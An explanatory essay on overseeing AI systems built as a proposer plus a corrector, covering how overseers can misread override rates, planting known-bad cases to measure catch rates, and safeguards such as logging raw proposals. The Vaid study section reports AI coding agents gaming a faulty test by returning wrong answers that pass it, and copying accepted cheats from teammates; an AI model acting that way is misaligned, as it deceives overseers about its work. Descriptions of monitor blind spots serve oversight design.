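A corrector that learns from a narrow set of mistakes may be weaker on others, but training can also make a corrector better in general. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model to write tests that reject wrong repairs. On a fixed set of repairs, which included mistakes from several sources, the final stage of training raised the share of wrong repairs the model rejected from 73.0% to 87.4%. The model also accepted more of the correct repairs.

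Defenders of fixed correctors can make a stronger argument, because a program that never learns can't lose abilities through training. Bolla tested the same kind of filter, with an exact simulator, on eight pairings of a policy and a benchmark, and it improved safety in all of them, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a single learned filter, unchanged, corrected a person operating a robot arm, a policy trained on unsafe demonstrations and a much better policy, and it didn't override the better policy needlessly.

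This objection is strongest where danger doesn't depend on the proposer. A robot arm that hits a glass breaks it whichever policy moved the arm. The objection is weaker where a better proposer makes more convincing mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic verifiers for language models, cites a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. An unchanged corrector can therefore catch a smaller share of errors when the proposer improves.

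### Why the joint record can stay good

Suppose 10% of a proposer's proposals are bad and the corrector catches 90% of those, so 1% of all proposals are bad and go uncaught. The proposer then improves until only 1% of its proposals are bad, while the corrector stops catching anything. The failure rate is still 1%. If an update then makes the proposer as bad as before, the failure rate rises to 10%.

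Lijo's theory of checking gives a reason to expect something like this even from sensible reviewers. Let q be the chance that a draft contains an error, and let κ be the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. After V minutes of checking, the chance that the draft has an error the reviewer hasn't found is

q × e^(−V/κ).

If an error costs R minutes to repair now and c minutes if it gets through, another minute of checking is worthwhile only while this chance is above

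κ / (c − R).

The reviewer therefore stops at the same remaining risk whether the drafts are bad or fairly good. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, that risk is 0.85%.

| True error rate | Rate the reviewer expects | Minutes of checking | Drafts with an error that slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.8 | 0.85% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.8 | 8.5% |

Improving the drafts from the first row to the second saves over eleven minutes per draft and leaves the failure rate unchanged. The third row shows what happens if the drafts get worse again and nobody tells the reviewer. The exact figures depend on Lijo's assumptions, such as that each draft contains at most one important error. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer also switched between checking nearly everything and nearly nothing, rather than reducing its checking gradually.

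A long record on varied work does test the parts if it includes days when the corrector was down or the proposer had just changed. A joint record is also good evidence for an operator who will keep the same pair doing the same work. Few people who use language-model agents are in that position, because developers replace the models so often.

### Two explanations for fewer overrides

Overseers who want more than the joint results often look at the override rate, the share of proposals that the corrector changes. Let b be the share of proposals that are bad and d the share of those that the corrector catches. If there are no needless overrides,

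override rate = b × d

failures that slip through = b × (1 − d).

Suppose the override rate falls from 9% to 3%. Here are two explanations:

| | Bad proposals | Share caught | Override rate | Slip through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| The proposer improved | 3.3% | 90% | 3% | 0.33% |
| The corrector got worse | 10% | 30% | 3% | 7% |

The failure rate in the last row is 21 times the rate in the row above it. Somebody will eventually notice the damage, but the log of overrides is identical in both rows, and an overseer who hopes for good news will read it as good news.

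An overseer who takes a low override rate as a sign of safety may choose a robot safety filter that allows more failures. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports tests of one policy, trained on safe demonstrations, with several filters. One filter overrode 9.3% of the policy's actions, and the robot failed in 51% of runs, compared with 44% with no filter. Another overrode 37.6%, and the robot failed in only 15% of runs, but it left 28% unfinished, up from 4% with no filter.

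To separate the two explanations, the overseer can plant 100 known bad proposals and count how many the corrector catches. It should catch about 90 if the proposer improved, but only about 30 if the corrector got worse. Chance will move these counts by only a few, so 100 cases are enough to tell the explanations apart. They are too few to detect a small decline, because a fall from 90 to 85 could easily be luck.

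The overseer can then estimate how many real proposals are bad by dividing the override rate by the catch rate. With a 3% override rate, the estimate is 3.3% if the corrector catches 90% of planted bad proposals and 10% if it catches 30%. This works only if the planted proposals are about as hard to catch as real bad ones. Planting some good proposals also helps, because a corrector that overrides at random would catch some bad ones too. For a coding agent, the test software must block a planted command if the reviewer approves it.

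### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports have done this for years with a system called threat image projection. It inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scans of 1% to 4% of the bags that a security screener checks. When the screener spots a suspicious item and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who detect too few of the planted images.

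Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests, and their odds of passing were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in their planted-image score.

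However, screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for planted images. So a screener who scores 90% on planted images may catch fewer than 90% of real threats, though the scores can still help to compare screeners or follow a trend.

Even comparing screeners takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. At first it took about 100 planted images per screener to reach 0.7, a common minimum, and about 360 to reach 0.9. By the end of the four years those numbers were 189 and 728, because average scores had risen so much that most screeners were near the top. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images. The data can't separate these explanations, so it's unclear how much of the rise reflects skill, which the test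 is meant to measure.

Some planted images also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. About a third showed a visible flaw or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were more common in images of loose items in a tray (65%) than in images of bags (8%).

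This seems to matter less than one might fear. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger found that screeners were better at spotting threats that lined up badly with the other contents of the bag, but they estimate that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

### Planting changes the corrector too

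Planted cases also make targets more common, which may counteract the effect of rarity. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the ordinary displays. Scattering 50 planted Ts among 250 ordinary displays helped them find more of the ordinary Ts without raising more false alarms.

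In another experiment, the students looked for both T and O. When all the planted targets were Ts, they got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that people looked first at shapes that resembled the target planted most often, which may explain this result. If baggage screening works the same way, planting only guns may not help screeners find bombs. The overseer would then see scores on the planted cases rise and could wrongly conclude that the screeners had become better at finding every kind of threat.

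Other evidence on whether planting test cases helps is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting test cases did no better than having two people screen each case.

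Planting bad proposals is therefore better established as a way to measure the corrector's catch rate than as a remedy for weakened oversight. The measured rate also reflects a corrector who is used to seeing planted cases. If the overseer stops planting them, bad proposals become rarer and the catch rate may fall.

### Errors planted for AI and expert reviewers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and Litvak had made the other seven by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. An overseer who tests systems by planting only wrong statements would never discover that weakness. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and nobody knows how closely these errors resemble those in real papers.

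Catching an error also has to lead to a correction. *EduPanel* (2026) reports an experiment in which human experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and only 10% of the correct ratings. But they seldom changed their own ratings afterwards, revising 21% when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. A test that counted objections to planted errors would make these experts look much more useful than one that counted changes to the final result.

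### When a rejected proposal spreads

A corrector's decisions can change later proposals even without retraining. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit code that failed the test or report the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by making the test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

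Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest solutions. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of the agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

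Vaid then showed agents records of the same cheat with different labels. Nearly all copied it when it was labelled "accepted", and most still copied it when it was labelled "rejected". In one experiment, adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat lowered copying from 96% to 68%. One likely reason copying persisted is that the record gave agents a method as well as permission. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, and agents could learn from the cheat how to pass it.

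In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and decided what to accept. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so its catch rate was nearly perfect. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. It's unclear how many would have cheated without seeing it. In other experiments, the cheating rate for agents with an empty record ranged from 0% to 44%, and was much higher when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

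Even so, the reviewer's near-perfect score shouldn't reassure an overseer of this system. About a third of the agents were submitting cheats, and only the reviewer kept those cheats from going through.

Warnings from honest agents helped most if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label in the record, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

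Cheating carried over to new problems in some conditions. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

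The results also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in real use. It does show that proposers can adapt to a corrector's decisions within a single job. This isn't co-adaptation through training, because neither the agents' weights nor the reviewer's changed.

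### What the safeguards reveal and cost

| Safeguard | What it reveals | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Log raw proposals | What the proposer would have done next | Covers only situations the pair reached |
| Freeze one part | Which part a change in results came from | The frozen part falls behind |
| Approve pairs of versions | Whether this combination works | Every update needs a new approval |
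| Retest after each update | Whether either part has got worse | Needs many cases, and they become familiar |
| Keep a fixed reference partner | How one part changes over time | The reference goes out of date |

Logging raw proposals usually takes little extra work, because the corrector receives them anyway. The training program in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* stores both the proposed and the corrected action at every step. For language-model agents, the log also has to include the information available to each component.

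A good corrector keeps the system out of danger, so the log contains few examples of what the proposer proposes in dangerous situations. An overseer can partly fill this gap by giving the proposer invented dangerous situations and recording its proposals without carrying them out. *Distilling Safety Filters* uses invented near-collisions in training, and its formula for how far an action breaks the filter's limits would also work for this test. The test reveals the proposer's next action, but not where a series of uncorrected actions would lead.

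Freezing one part makes changes much easier to explain. If the corrector is a program that hasn't changed and the override rate falls, the cause must lie in the proposals or the situations. But freezing a part can also hurt performance. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) trained a model to solve problems while another part judged its answers. When the judge was frozen, its error rate rose as the solver improved, and the system did worse on all five benchmarks than when both parts kept learning. *V1* (2026) similarly found that a model learned to judge solutions better from its own current attempts than from old ones.

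Letting the corrector learn can also make it worse. Under one training method that *CoVerRL* (2026) tested, the verifier ended up rejecting every solution, right or wrong, and the system's final accuracy fell from about 45% to nearly zero. Part of the fix was to give the verifier equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples. A frozen verifier couldn't have collapsed like this, so freezing seems best for correctors whose standard doesn't depend on the proposer, such as a rule against collisions, though human correctors can't be frozen.

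Approving versions of the policy and filter as a pair fits the evidence well, because a joint record describes one particular pair. Wu and colleagues describe using the same filter in training and deployment as critical to their method for robots. An organisation that approved the policy and the filter separately could install a combination that nobody had tested. But pair approval slows urgent repairs, and finding out how the policy would behave if the filter failed still requires a separate test with the filter off, in a simulator or another setting where a failure would do no harm.

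Retesting after each update is the most direct way to deal with a changed partner, but it can take a lot of work. To be 95% confident that a drafter's error rate is below the 0.85% in Lijo's example, an overseer would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. The overseer also needs fresh cases, since a corrector that has seen the old ones may recognise them. Tests at regular intervals are necessary too, because behaviour can change between updates. Vaid's agents changed their behaviour while their weights stayed the same, and human reviewers get used to a machine with nothing to signal the change.

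A fixed reference partner makes those tests comparable. Mohsin and colleagues gave each version of their verifier the same bank of labelled repairs, so a higher score couldn't come from easier repairs. An overseer can similarly test each new version of a proposer with an old corrector, repeating the swap test over time. A drop in score with the old corrector is a reason to investigate, although it may only mean that the new proposer suits its current partner better. The bank also needs new mistakes from time to time, but if the overseer keeps some old cases, the scores on those will still show the trend.

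A small team that can't implement all five safeguards should probably start by logging raw proposals and planting bad ones, after updates and at regular intervals. The log shows whether the proposer has improved, and the planted cases show whether the corrector still works. The team can do both while the parts keep adapting. For a system that could kill someone or destroy data, the team should also test the proposer without its corrector before relying on either component.
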